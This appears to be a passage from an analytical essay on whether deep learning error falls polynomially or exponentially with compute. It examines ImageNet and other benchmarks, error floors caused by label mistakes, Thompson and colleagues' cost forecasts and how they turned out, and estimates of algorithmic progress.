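Ord thinks better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing the exponent. He cites estimates that compute grew about fourfold a year while algorithmic improvements cut the requirement by a factor of about three each year. At those rates, halving the loss would take about ten years with extra compute alone, or under six with both.

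In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion of this essay and others by Ord, Ben West objected that although costs may rise exponentially, OpenAI argues that the value of better models does too. The company had published charts showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord replied that if compute were causing the revenue, revenue would have to grow almost in direct proportion to compute, which would be surprising when the loss improves so slowly. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford.

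West's objection is still a good one against any argument that infers a halt in progress directly from a steep curve. A curve of error against compute shows how much compute an improvement takes, but not how much the improvement is worth. Ord accepted part of this in the original essay, writing that financial returns might scale much better than the technical measures.

In the discussion, Ord also said that he was neutral on whether the official scaling laws would continue to hold. He was concerned that adding compute would bring fewer useful capabilities, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He allowed that new ways of using compute might keep arriving, so that the long-run trend would be a series of S-curves, each levelling off as the next takes over. If so, a within-model curve could bend while the across-field curve stays straight.

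### Why power laws might arise

A theory that explained the power laws could indicate how far they extend. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) groups scaling laws with simple empirical laws in physics, such as Kepler's and Hooke's. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and Hooke's law fails once a spring stretches too far.

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a leading hypothesis is that scaling laws reflect the structure of the data. In a version of this idea, Zou and colleagues treat learning as going through a long list of patterns, from the most common to the rarest, and show that the remaining reducible loss depends on how much of the list remains. For example, suppose the frequency of the pattern at rank k is proportional to 1/k². After a model learns the K most common patterns, the total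 frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/K.

How error falls with compute then depends on how K grows. If K is proportional to a power of compute, the error follows a power law. If K grows with the logarithm of compute, 1/E is a straight line against log C, which is the exponential form. A long list of patterns therefore doesn't by itself favour either curve. The exponential would be more plausible if there were a reason for each additional pattern to multiply the compute needed for learning.

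Barkeshli and colleagues showed that power laws can arise without such a list. They built a network of 8,192 points joined at random by about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point along them. They then trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next point. The points had similar numbers of links, so the data contained no power law. The model's loss still fell as a power law in both model size and the amount of data.

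They then trained models on simplified versions of English, down to text where each word depends only on the previous word. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, while the exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text.

Liu and Gore go further and propose that the design of language models fixes the exponents, whatever the data. They identify three sources of loss:

- **Training time:** the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities makes learning slow down as the predictions become more confident. This part of the loss falls as the cube root of training time, and so roughly as the cube root of the amount of data.
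- **Width:** a model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so they interfere with each other. This part falls as 1/width.
- **Depth:** the layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. This part falls as 1/depth.

The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, each is proportional to the cube root of N, so the last two parts of the loss fall as N^(−1/3). With N and D both growing as the square root of compute, the total falls as C^(−1/6). The fits to Chinchilla and two other families of language models are consistent with this, although one family, Pythia, covers too narrow a range of sizes to test width and depth well.

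The exponents changed in experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, which is evidence against a rule that holds for all data. Their models were much smaller, however, and Liu and Gore expect their rule to hold only for large, well-trained ones. If Liu and Gore are right, better data and designs will shift the curve without making it steeper, until someone finds a kind of model with different exponents. That would support the polynomial form for language-model loss, but it wouldn't settle which form fits ImageNet errors, because their theory is about language models.

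### Exponential progress in other fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the companion paper described earlier, Thompson and colleagues collected performance and computing power in five fields. They fitted each outcome as a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, and then refitted the data as a power law:

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | R², straight line | R², power law |
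|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points of drilling success | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The straight line has the higher R² in three fields and the power law in two, but R² values aren't comparable between forms fitted on different scales. Even with a fair comparison, the two forms would be hard to tell apart for weather. The error fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees, so the curves would differ by only about 5% at the midpoint, about the same as the scatter around the power law.

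For chess, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds by ten. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies them by 10^(242/400), or about 4. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent, the standard Elo formula gives these results, counting a draw as half a win:

| Computing power | Expected score | Share of points lost |
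|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 80% | 20% |
| 100 times | 94% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 times | 98.5% | 1.5% |

This is a power law in the odds. Compute grows as the odds raised to the power 400/242, or about 1.65, so doubling the odds takes only about three times as much compute. Once the program is winning most games, halving its share of lost points takes about the same increase. On ImageNet, the fitted polynomial requires about 1,800 times as much compute to halve the error. The same chess results thus show compute growing exponentially if performance is measured in Elo points, but as a low-degree polynomial if it is measured as one divided by the failure rate, as in the deep learning study.

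Elo also has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted results unchanged but would change the power-law fit, so the power law's lower R² in chess has little meaning. The same calculation may not hold for Go, where players' ranks were converted into ratings with a European Go Federation formula.

Outcomes in oil exploration and protein folding have a maximum value. BP's fitted gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power would take a success rate from zero to 100% in fewer than three such increases, but the company's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which is more than five. According to the paper, drilling became harder as the easier sites ran out, which lowered the success rate by about 14 points a year. The plotted data exclude this trend, so some of the adjusted success rates are above 100%. The protein-folding result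 comes from only five models.

None of these fits uses the exponential form from the ImageNet forecast, but the paper gives a reason to expect the computing power needed for some tasks to grow exponentially. If each chess position allows ten moves, a program must check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead, so depth grows only with the logarithm of computing power. In weather forecasting, by contrast, the growth is polynomial, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computing power. It is an open question whether recognizing the hardest photographs is more like chess search or weather forecasting.

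### Should forecasters use within-model or across-field studies?

In 2020, Gwern objected that Thompson and colleagues had relied on scattered results from different papers and ignored controlled experiments. He argued that other researchers had measured the effect of scale precisely by enlarging fixed designs. The main text of the first version has no comparison with those experiments. The 2022 version added one and defended the use of results from across the field.

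Thompson and colleagues also argue that a steep slope can mean the small models are bad, rather than that larger ones will be good. They imagine a leading model that becomes useless if its training uses one fewer operation. On a graph, it would seem to improve enormously with compute, but nobody could use that slope to predict a better model.

They apply this to three families of image classifiers, measuring compute by the operations in one pass through the network:

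- **ResNet**, an influential design from 2015, improved much faster with compute than the field as a whole. But its models were not competitive with the best ones of similar size, which the authors take as a sign that the smaller versions were especially weak.
- **NASNet**, which came out of an automated search for good designs, had a scaling exponent of 5.3, against 12.2 for the field. If that held, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the record. Thompson and colleagues infer from the absence of such a model that NASNet doesn't scale that well.
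- **EfficientNet** had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's, and was close to the best available at most levels of compute.

The warning about weak small models is sound for any family that its designers tuned at one size and then shrank. It applies less to experiments that tune the training separately at each size. Barkeshli and colleagues, for example, define the loss at each size as the lowest across a range of training settings. Designers can also enlarge a family and check whether the larger models match the prediction.

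The NASNet argument is weaker. Researchers usually move on to newer designs, so perhaps nobody has trained a NASNet that large, and the lack of a recorded result doesn't count as a failed test. Going from 9% error to 1% would take about five orders of magnitude more compute with an exponent of 5.3, and nearly twelve with an exponent of 12.2.

Thompson and colleagues expected the field to improve faster with compute than any single design, because the field also benefits from new ideas. They attribute the exceptions to scaling down, which exaggerates the slope. Errors in the compute figures could also contribute, because they flatten the across-field line. When Thompson and colleagues held the year of publication constant in their main ImageNet regression, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5. The higher figure is the fairer one to compare with a within-model study, because it removes the average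 effect of new ideas, and both NASNet and EfficientNet did better than 15.5.

Gwern's objection is the stronger argument about the shape of the curve. Controlled experiments can detect a bend that the scatter between published models would hide, and the first version of the study did not mention such evidence. The 2022 reply mostly compares slopes, all of which assume the polynomial form. It mentions one sign of the exponential form, in plots from a review of pruning (removing parameters from a network to make it smaller). But pruning is a form of scaling down, so by the authors' own argument it is poor evidence about larger models.

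Thompson and colleagues have the better case on how much compute the next record will take, because the team that sets it will probably use a new design, and experiments on an old design can't include that improvement. But extending the across-field line to 1% error assumes that new ideas will keep arriving at the same rate per tenfold increase in compute. Controlled experiments can't test that assumption, and it could fail even if the line fits past records.

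## What if error cannot fall to zero?

The polynomial and exponential curves both keep falling towards zero error, so each gives a finite compute estimate for any error rate above zero. A real benchmark may have an error floor above zero. If some answers in its key are wrong or arbitrary, even a perfect model will lose points for disagreeing with them. If ImageNet's floor is above 1%, no amount of compute would be enough to reach 1% error, and the estimates of 10^33 and 10^92 operations are both wrong.

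Thompson and colleagues note that a large enough network can approximate any function, so in theory more parameters and data can achieve any level of performance. This means error need not level off above zero because the model is too simple for the task, but it could still do so because of flaws in the benchmark's labels.

### Where a floor comes from

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether each picture showed that class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes the problems this caused. Many pictures show several objects, but only one label counts as correct. People judged each suggested label on its own, so a feather boa could pass as a "quill" and a school bus as a "passenger car". Some classes are practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

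How much ambiguous pictures raise the error floor depends on how predictable their labels are. If two labels fit a picture equally well and the answer key's label was chosen at random, no model can be right on more than half of such pictures on average. If these pictures made up 2% of the test, they alone would put the floor at 1%. If the labelling process nearly always favoured one of the two labels, a model could learn to predict that label and make almost no errors on these pictures.

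*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have exact copies in the training set, and every copy has a different label from its validation image. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model got 57.5% of these 797 images wrong. That is about 458 mistakes, and a 1% error rate allows only 500 on the whole validation set. Retraining without the copies helped only slightly.

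### How many labels are wrong?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model's predictions to find suspicious labels and then asked people to check them. On ImageNet, their method flagged 5,440 images, and five crowd workers looked at each one. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three workers agreed with it. They found 2,916 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the test set. Nobody checked the other images, so the true figure could be higher. Across ten datasets, the average share of wrong labels was at least 3.3%.

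Beyer and colleagues collected alternative labels from a range of image models. Five people then judged the suggestions for each of the 24,889 images where the models didn't all agree with the original label. The new label set, called ReaL, allows several correct answers per image and leaves 3,163 images with no label. The original label is among the accepted ones for only 90% of the remaining images.

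The most thorough audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Seven trained annotators relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. These include 1,886 images that show nothing from any ImageNet class and 4,150 whose original label isn't among the new ones. A third of the images have more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier audits. The new labels will have mistakes too, since many of the classes are wildlife and the annotators weren't wildlife experts.

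*CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) corrected 7.0% of the labels in CoNLL 2003, the name-recognition benchmark. Before the correction, 47% of leading models' apparent errors were correct predictions. If the same share applied to the 5.4% error that Thompson and colleagues list as the best of 2022, label noise would account for about 2.5 points of it, leaving 2.9%. The best models reach an F1 score of 97.1% on the corrected data, which also corresponds to 2.9% error.

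| Benchmark | Target error rates | Evidence of a floor |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5%, 1% | Audits found 5.8%, 10% and 12% of labels wrong |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2%, 1% | Relabelling changed 7.0% of labels |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2%, 1% | People get about 18% wrong, by exact match |

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), the Baidu study mentioned earlier, suggests using people's best error rate as an upper bound on the irreducible error. On SQuAD, the question-answering benchmark, that bound is loose, because models had already beaten the human score by 2022. An exact match requires choosing the same words as the person who wrote the answer key, and models can learn such habits of wording from thousands of examples.

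### Models can learn the mistakes

Models can also learn a labelling process's mistakes, so their measured error can fall below the share of wrong labels. When the same process labels the training and test images, both sets contain similar mistakes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would score about 30% on ImageNet's "desktop computer" class, where most pictures also show a monitor and a keyboard, but two leading models scored 71%.

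The accuracies published by Volkov and colleagues show the same effect for EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels. On the 4,150 images where the annotators rejected the original label but found another valid one, EVA-02 gives a valid answer about a third of the time. Its overall score implies that it repeats the rejected label on at least another third of these images. Correcting the labels therefore raises its accuracy only from 91.33% to 91.38%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that relies less on such labels, gains five percentage points.

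A model could in principle achieve an error rate below the share of wrong labels, but to reach the 1% target it would have to reproduce nearly all of them. If 6,036 labels are wrong and the model can disagree with only 500 labels, it must reproduce at least 5,536 of the wrong ones, or 92%, while getting almost everything else right. For the 5% target, it must reproduce at least 59%. As more compute goes into meeting such a target, the result becomes a poorer measure of the ability to recognize objects.

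Correcting the labels can make the measured error much smaller. Vasudevan and colleagues had five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes their model made on a subset of about 20,000 images that already had multiple labels. In 298 cases, the prediction was correct or unclear, or the label was faulty. A second model, Greedy Soups, had an error of 9.1% on the full test with the original labels and 1.4% on the subset after the same kind of review. The best human had an error of 2.6% on a sample of 1,000 images.

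The 1.4% figure is probably too low. The experts reviewed only predictions that had counted as wrong, so a model still got credit for repeating a bad label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every image, and EVA-02's error on their labels is 8.6%, even though any valid label counts as correct. On the images where they kept the original label, its error is about 3%.

### A power law with a floor

The usual way to include a floor is to add a constant to the power law:

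E = E₀ + kC^(−b)

Here E₀ is the floor, C is the training compute, and k and b are positive constants. The rest of the error, E − E₀, is the reducible error. Solving for compute gives

C = (k/(E − E₀))^(1/b)

As E approaches E₀, the denominator approaches zero and the required compute goes to infinity. The equation has no solution for targets at or below this floor.

Suppose ImageNet had a floor of 4% and the curve passed through the two points used earlier, 24% and 9% error, which are about 4.6 orders of magnitude of compute apart. The reducible error falls from 20 points to 5, a factor of four, so the scaling exponent 1/b is 4.6 divided by log 4, or about 7.6. Going below 9% then takes this many further orders of magnitude:

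| Target error | Power law, no floor | Power law, 4% floor | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 4.5% | 3.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| 4.1% | 3.7 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| 4.01% | 3.8 | 20.5 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 10.3 | no finite amount | 58.6 |

A researcher who fitted a plain power law through the same two points would get an exponent of 10.8 instead of 7.6. The plain law treats the whole error as reducible, so it understates how well the reducible part responds to compute. At any given error rate, the exponent that a plain power law would need is

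(1/b) × E/(E − E₀)

In the example, the local exponent is 9.1 at 24% error, 13.7 at 9% and 38 at 5%. The plain fit averages this exponent over the range of the data and then holds it fixed. The fitted exponent is therefore too high for the reducible error, but the fit's forecasts for lower error rates are still too optimistic.

### How a floor can look like an exponential

Data from a power law with a floor can easily look exponential, because in both forms the exponent that a plain power law would need rises as the error falls. For example, a power law with a floor of about 6.5% and an exponent of 5.4 matches the exponential curve at both ends and the midpoint of the range from 24% to 9% error. Between those points, the two curves differ by less than 2% of the error rate, which is much smaller than the typical scatter of published ImageNet models around the fitted line, about 12%.

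The curves separate below 9% error. The exponential reaches 5% with 5.9 more orders of magnitude of compute, whereas the power law never gets below 6.5%. So an exponential curve could fit well because error has a floor. In that case, the exponential would forecast a finite amount of compute for 1% error when no amount would reach it.

The ImageNet data can't show whether error has a 4% floor. With that floor, the error at the midpoint is 14.0%, compared with 14.7% without it. That difference is less than half the gap between the polynomial and the exponential. Telling those two curves apart would take about 60 independent models. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 4% floor would take more than 300.

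### What the fitted floors show

Some controlled experiments on ImageNet include a floor in the fit. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. After further training on ImageNet itself, the best models at each level of compute followed this curve, as Zhai and colleagues report:

E = 0.09 + 0.26 × (C + 0.01)^(−0.35)

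C is measured in days of work by one core of a Google TPUv3 chip. The fitted floor is 9%, so this curve never reaches either of ImageNet's targets, 5% and 1%. The largest model's error of 9.55% is already close to the floor.

The reducible error has an exponent of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, so halving it takes only about seven times the compute. But a power law without a floor, drawn through this curve's values at 10 and 10,000 core-days (20.6% and 10.0%), has an exponent of 9.6. A floor can therefore make a modest exponent look much larger. The 9.6 is close to the 10.8 that Thompson and colleagues found across the field, but the two studies use different models and measure compute differently, so the match may be a coincidence.

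The 9% floor applies to one way of training models, and the lowest error possible on ImageNet may be below it. When Zhai and colleagues gave the models only ten labelled examples per class instead of training them further on all of ImageNet, the fitted floor was 12%, and it rose to 24% when they also used a smaller public dataset for the initial training. The test images were the same each time, so their labels can't account for most of the 24% floor. Zhai and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not hold at larger scales or for other types of model.

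*Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) uses a curve with the same four constants to study vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares called patches. It finds that the best patch size changes with the compute available. The curve for one design may therefore flatten where researchers would switch to another, and the curve for the whole field could continue below the first design's floor.

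Very hard questions can also look like an error floor. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tested five series of vision-language models on 3,166 questions about images, varying the compute used to answer each question. It classed 34.1% of the question-and-series pairs as "ceiling bound". Even in the quarter of settings with the most compute, average accuracy on these pairs was only 8.6%, and 85.3% of them stayed below 20% accuracy. The study varied the compute for answering, not for training. Its results also don't rule out that much larger models would succeed, because the data can't show whether an unsolved question is unsolvable.

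### Two readings of the Chinchilla curve

The same problem comes up with language models. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord concludes from the bend in the Chinchilla results that the compute required grows faster than polynomially, which is even worse scaling than in the earlier OpenAI results.

The bend could also come from a power law with a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained the Chinchilla models, fitted the loss L with this equation:

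L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again parameters and training data, and L₀ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. When a developer divides compute C between N and D to minimize loss, the last two terms fall at the same rate as C grows, and the equation becomes L = L₀ + kC^(−b), with b = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 1/3, b is 1/6, the value that Liu and Gore proposed.

An invented example shows how strong the bend can be. Take a floor of 2, a starting loss of 4 and an exponent b of 1/6:

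| Compute, relative to the start | Total loss | Reducible loss | Power of 1/L at which compute grew since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 10^3 | 2.63 | 0.63 | 17 |
| 10^6 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 38 |
| 10^9 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 108 |

Judged by total loss, scaling gets rapidly worse. Compute still grows as the sixth power of one over the reducible loss throughout.

Ord's description of the total loss is correct on either reading. The disagreement is about whether the bend means models are getting worse at turning compute into better predictions. Text is partly unpredictable because several words could often come next, and even a perfect model can't know which one the writer chose. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the irreducible loss as this unpredictability, known as the entropy of the data, and finds power laws plus a constant in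 models of images too.

The power law with a floor is the better reading. The loss can't reach zero on unpredictable text, so its curve has to bend away from a plain power law eventually, even if models keep learning at the same rate. But this doesn't prove that the reducible part follows a power law. Researchers estimate L₀ from the same curve, and their choice of value can straighten a curve that bends for another reason, such as poorly chosen model sizes. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) notes that error follows a power law in compute only if developers choose the best model size for each budget.

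### More flexible curves

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

E = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀)/(1 + (C/C₁)^b)

E₁ is the error with almost no compute, which on ImageNet is 99.9% for a model that guesses among 1,000 equally common classes. C₁ is the compute at which the error is halfway between E₁ and E₀. With much more compute than C₁, the curve becomes a power law with a floor. The (C + 0.01) in the curve for vision transformers similarly keeps the error finite when compute is close to zero.

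A broken power law changes slope at some point. With one break, it is

E = E₀ + kC^(−b) × (1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Well below C₁, the reducible error falls as C^(−b). Well above it, the error falls as C^(−(b + c)), so progress speeds up if c is positive and slows down if c is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. This curve has six constants, and each further break adds three more. Thompson and colleagues had only 12 models for each of SQuAD and CoNLL.

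Extra constants help describe a bend the data already cover, but they don't help predict the next one. Until the data reach C₁, c and f have almost no effect on the fit, so the data can't determine them, and a forecaster who leaves out later breaks is assuming there are none.

An error floor adds only one constant to the curve, but it can change the forecast completely. For the curves through 24% and 9% error, reaching 5% takes about 560 times more compute with no floor, about 200,000 times more with a 4% floor, and is impossible with a 6.5% floor. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits its curves only to models below a compute threshold, so readers can check its forecasts of ImageNet error against larger models. A forecaster could also set the floor from an audit of the benchmark's labels instead of estimating it from the curve,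 but would still have to judge how many of the wrong labels future models will learn to repeat.

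## What became of the targets?

By December 2026, no known model had reached the easier of the two ImageNet targets, 5% error. The lowest reported error is 6.4%, from a 2024 paper that also gives a much higher figure for the same benchmark. Over the same period, developers trained general-purpose models with several times the compute that the polynomial curve predicts for 5% error, but they weren't trying to improve ImageNet scores.

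### ImageNet since 2022

CoCa, a model that learns from images and captions, held the ImageNet record, with 9.0% error, when Thompson and colleagues published the 2022 version of their study. It was still first in May 2026 on an unofficial leaderboard, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). Volkov and colleagues measured a slightly lower error for EVA-02 in their relabelling study, 8.7% on the original labels.

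Two papers report larger gains. In *OmniVec*, Srivastava and Sharma (2024) trained one network on several kinds of data, including images, video, audio and text. Its ImageNet error was 11.4%, which fell to 7.6% after further training on ImageNet. *OmniVec2* (2024) reports an error of 6.4% for the follow-up network after the same kind of final training. But elsewhere it gives an accuracy of 89.3%, an error of 10.7%, which may describe the network before that training. Neither model is in Codesota's top three.

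The table uses the earlier ImageNet equations to show how much compute each curve predicts for these error rates, not how much the models actually used.

| Result | Error | Polynomial, FLOP | Exponential, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa, 2022 | 9.0% | 10^23.3 | 10^24.0 |
| OmniVec, 2024 | 7.6% | 10^24.1 | 10^25.5 |
| OmniVec2, 2024 | 6.4% | 10^24.9 | 10^27.4 |
| Easier target | 5% | 10^26.0 | 10^30.8 |

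If the 6.4% error is right, it is evidence against the exponential curve, which predicts that an error that low takes about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. That is nearly three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run of 2026. OmniVec2, a research model from 2024, can't have used that much and probably used several orders of magnitude less. The result is weaker evidence for or against the polynomial, because there is no compute total for OmniVec2 to compare with the polynomial's prediction of 10^24.9 operations.

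The field has missed the target Thompson and colleagues set, which was for ImageNet's original labels. Peychev, Müller and colleagues note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that leading models already have error below 5% on some corrected label sets, though EVA-02's error is still 8.6% on the labels from Volkov and colleagues.

Researchers also still use ImageNet. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for evaluating visual recognition, including in language models that accept images.

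### The other three benchmarks

The figures for the other benchmarks are older, so they show only that the targets were unmet on the dates given. Newer models may have lower errors.

| Benchmark | Lowest error in the 2022 study | Easier target | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 36.7% | 30% | 39.9% for OmniVec2, 2024 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 9.4% | 2% | – |
| CoNLL 2003 | 5.4% | 2% | 2.9% on corrected labels, 2023 |

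The 30% error target on MS COCO, the object-detection benchmark, is the most useful test of the two curves because it is affordable under both. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take 10^23 operations and cost $1 million on the polynomial curve, or take 10^24 operations and cost $100 million on the exponential. If detectors trained with well over 10^24 operations still had errors far above 30%, both curves would be too optimistic.

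On SQuAD, the question-answering benchmark, the forecast depends heavily on how the answers are scored. The 2020 version gave partial credit and started from an error of 4.6%. Its polynomial curve reached a 2% error at 10^24 operations, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly a thousand times that. The 2022 version required exact matches, and its forecast for a 2% error was 10^29 operations, about a hundred times what GPT-6 Astra used. Researchers also have the least reason to keep working on SQuAD, since the best model of 2022 already made about half as many errors as people did.

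In 2023, the best models on CoNLL, the name-recognition benchmark, were within a percentage point of the 2% target when scored against the corrected labels. To reach 2% on the original labels, a model would have to reproduce many of their mistakes.

### What the 2021 article predicted

Thompson and colleagues published *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* online on 24 September 2021, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum printed it in its October issue. In the caption to a pair of charts, they write that extending the gains of recent years "might suggest" an ImageNet error of 5% by 2025. They add that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The upper chart plots error against the calendar year, and the lower chart plots it against compute and carbon emissions.

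The date was a hedged extrapolation of a trend, and it was wrong. The emissions figure applied only if someone trained a model with 5% error at the cost implied by the curve. Nobody is known to have done so, so the figure remains untested.

The authors actually expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to let progress languish, which covers almost every outcome. Only a team that spent the full projected amount on compute would have contradicted them. CoCa was still first on Codesota's leaderboard four years after setting its record, which looks like languishing, but wrong labels could also have slowed progress, even if compute had been free.

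The comparison with New York was reasonable for the 2020 estimate it was based on, which was 10^10 pounds of carbon dioxide, or about 4.5 million tonnes. IO+'s *AI could soon emit as much CO2 as New York* (2025) gives New York City's 2023 emissions as 52.2 million tonnes, or about 4.4 million a month. The 2022 version of the paper cut the estimate to 10^8 pounds, about eight hours of the city's emissions, so by 2025 the paper's own figures no longer supported the comparison.

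In December 2025, news reports made a similar comparison, under headlines such as eWeek's *AI Surge in 2025 Generated As Much CO2 As NYC*. They covered a study by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, who estimated that AI systems could account for 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. The study doesn't confirm the 2021 article's forecast, because the estimate covers all AI systems over a whole year and the forecast was for training a single image classifier.

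### Did anyone spend that much?

Thompson and colleagues expected the costs to keep anyone from reaching the totals they projected. For the easier ImageNet target, the totals on the polynomial curve were 10^26 operations and about $1 billion. Developers have since passed the compute figure. By the estimates given earlier, Grok 4 used about five times as much compute and GPT-6 Astra about nine times as much.

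The cost of these runs is less certain, but it can be roughly estimated. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) treats 30% of the maximum as a reasonable baseline in training. At that rate, and at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 operations. GPT-6 Astra's training would then cost about $1.7 billion, excluding staff and failed experiments, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $200 million.

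So a developer has probably spent about $1 billion on a single training run. In the 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues cited GPT-3, which cost more than $4 million to train, as a sign that expense was already limiting research. OpenAI had found a mistake in the model's setup but decided that retraining was too expensive. On the assumptions above, GPT-6 Astra cost about 400 times as much to train as GPT-3.

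The expectation that nobody would spend such sums was therefore wrong for the lowest projections. It still holds for the harder targets, which require at least 10^31 operations even on the polynomial curve. Companies will pay for a model that can write, program and answer questions, but a benchmark score alone would hardly justify the same price.

These training runs don't test the ImageNet curve, because general-purpose models aren't built to match ImageNet's labels. A developer could test it by giving a model like GPT-6 Astra further training on ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues count pre-training as part of a model's compute, so the total would include the original training run. The polynomial predicts an error of about 4% for that much compute, and the exponential nearly 7%.

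### How much compute do better algorithms save?

In Thompson and colleagues' ImageNet regression with a time trend, the logarithm of the error fell by 0.065 for each tenfold increase in compute and by 0.022 for each year. The ratio of the two gives the earlier figure, that a tenfold increase in compute reduces error as much as three years of better algorithms.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

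Erdil and Besiroglu extended the 2020 dataset of Thompson and colleagues to 124 ImageNet models. When errors are low, their model is approximately

E = A/C^α + B/D^β

Here C is compute, D is the number of training images, and A and B can fall each year as algorithms improve. They found a clear fall in A but no statistically significant fall in B, so the improvements mostly made more efficient use of compute, rather than of data.

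Research on language models gives similar rates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Thompson co-wrote, estimates that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from Thompson's group, accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold over the same period.

| Evidence | Time for the compute requirement to halve | Saving after three years |
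|---|---|---|
| ImageNet regression with a time trend, 2022 | 11 months | 10 times |
| AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 5 times |
| 124 ImageNet models, 2022 | 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25) | 16 times (about 3 to 500) |
| Historical language models, 2024 | 8 months | 23 times |
| Language-model experiments, extrapolated, 2025 | 11 months | 9 times |

The rate also depends on the accuracy chosen for the comparison. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. Older methods might need almost unlimited compute to match today's best results, so any newer method that matches them looks enormously more efficient. A rate measured at AlexNet's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to progress towards 5% error.

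Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. They changed one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averaged each factor's contribution across the orders. Algorithms account for about 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2017 design. For the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to three later, larger models, algorithms account for only 25% to 30%, more compute for 42% to 50%, and more data for most of the rest.

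The time trend in the 2022 regression would lower the record from 9.0% to about 7.3% by 2026 with no increase in compute. If compute for ImageNet models had also grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for notable AI models, the record would be about 5.1%. OmniVec2's 6.4% lies between these predictions, while EVA-02's 8.7% is worse than both. ImageNet progress therefore nearly stopped unless the OmniVec2 figure is right, in which case it continued at its old pace.

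### Do algorithms change the constant or the exponent?

In the polynomial form, compute equals K × (1/E)^p, where E is the error rate, K is a constant and p is the scaling exponent. A better algorithm can lower K, which cuts compute by the same factor at every error rate. It can also lower p, which cuts compute by a larger factor as the error rate falls.

For an estimate of what algorithms save, the right exponent is 15.5, the value from the regression with the time trend, because the usual exponent already includes the average effect of new ideas. Starting from 9% error:

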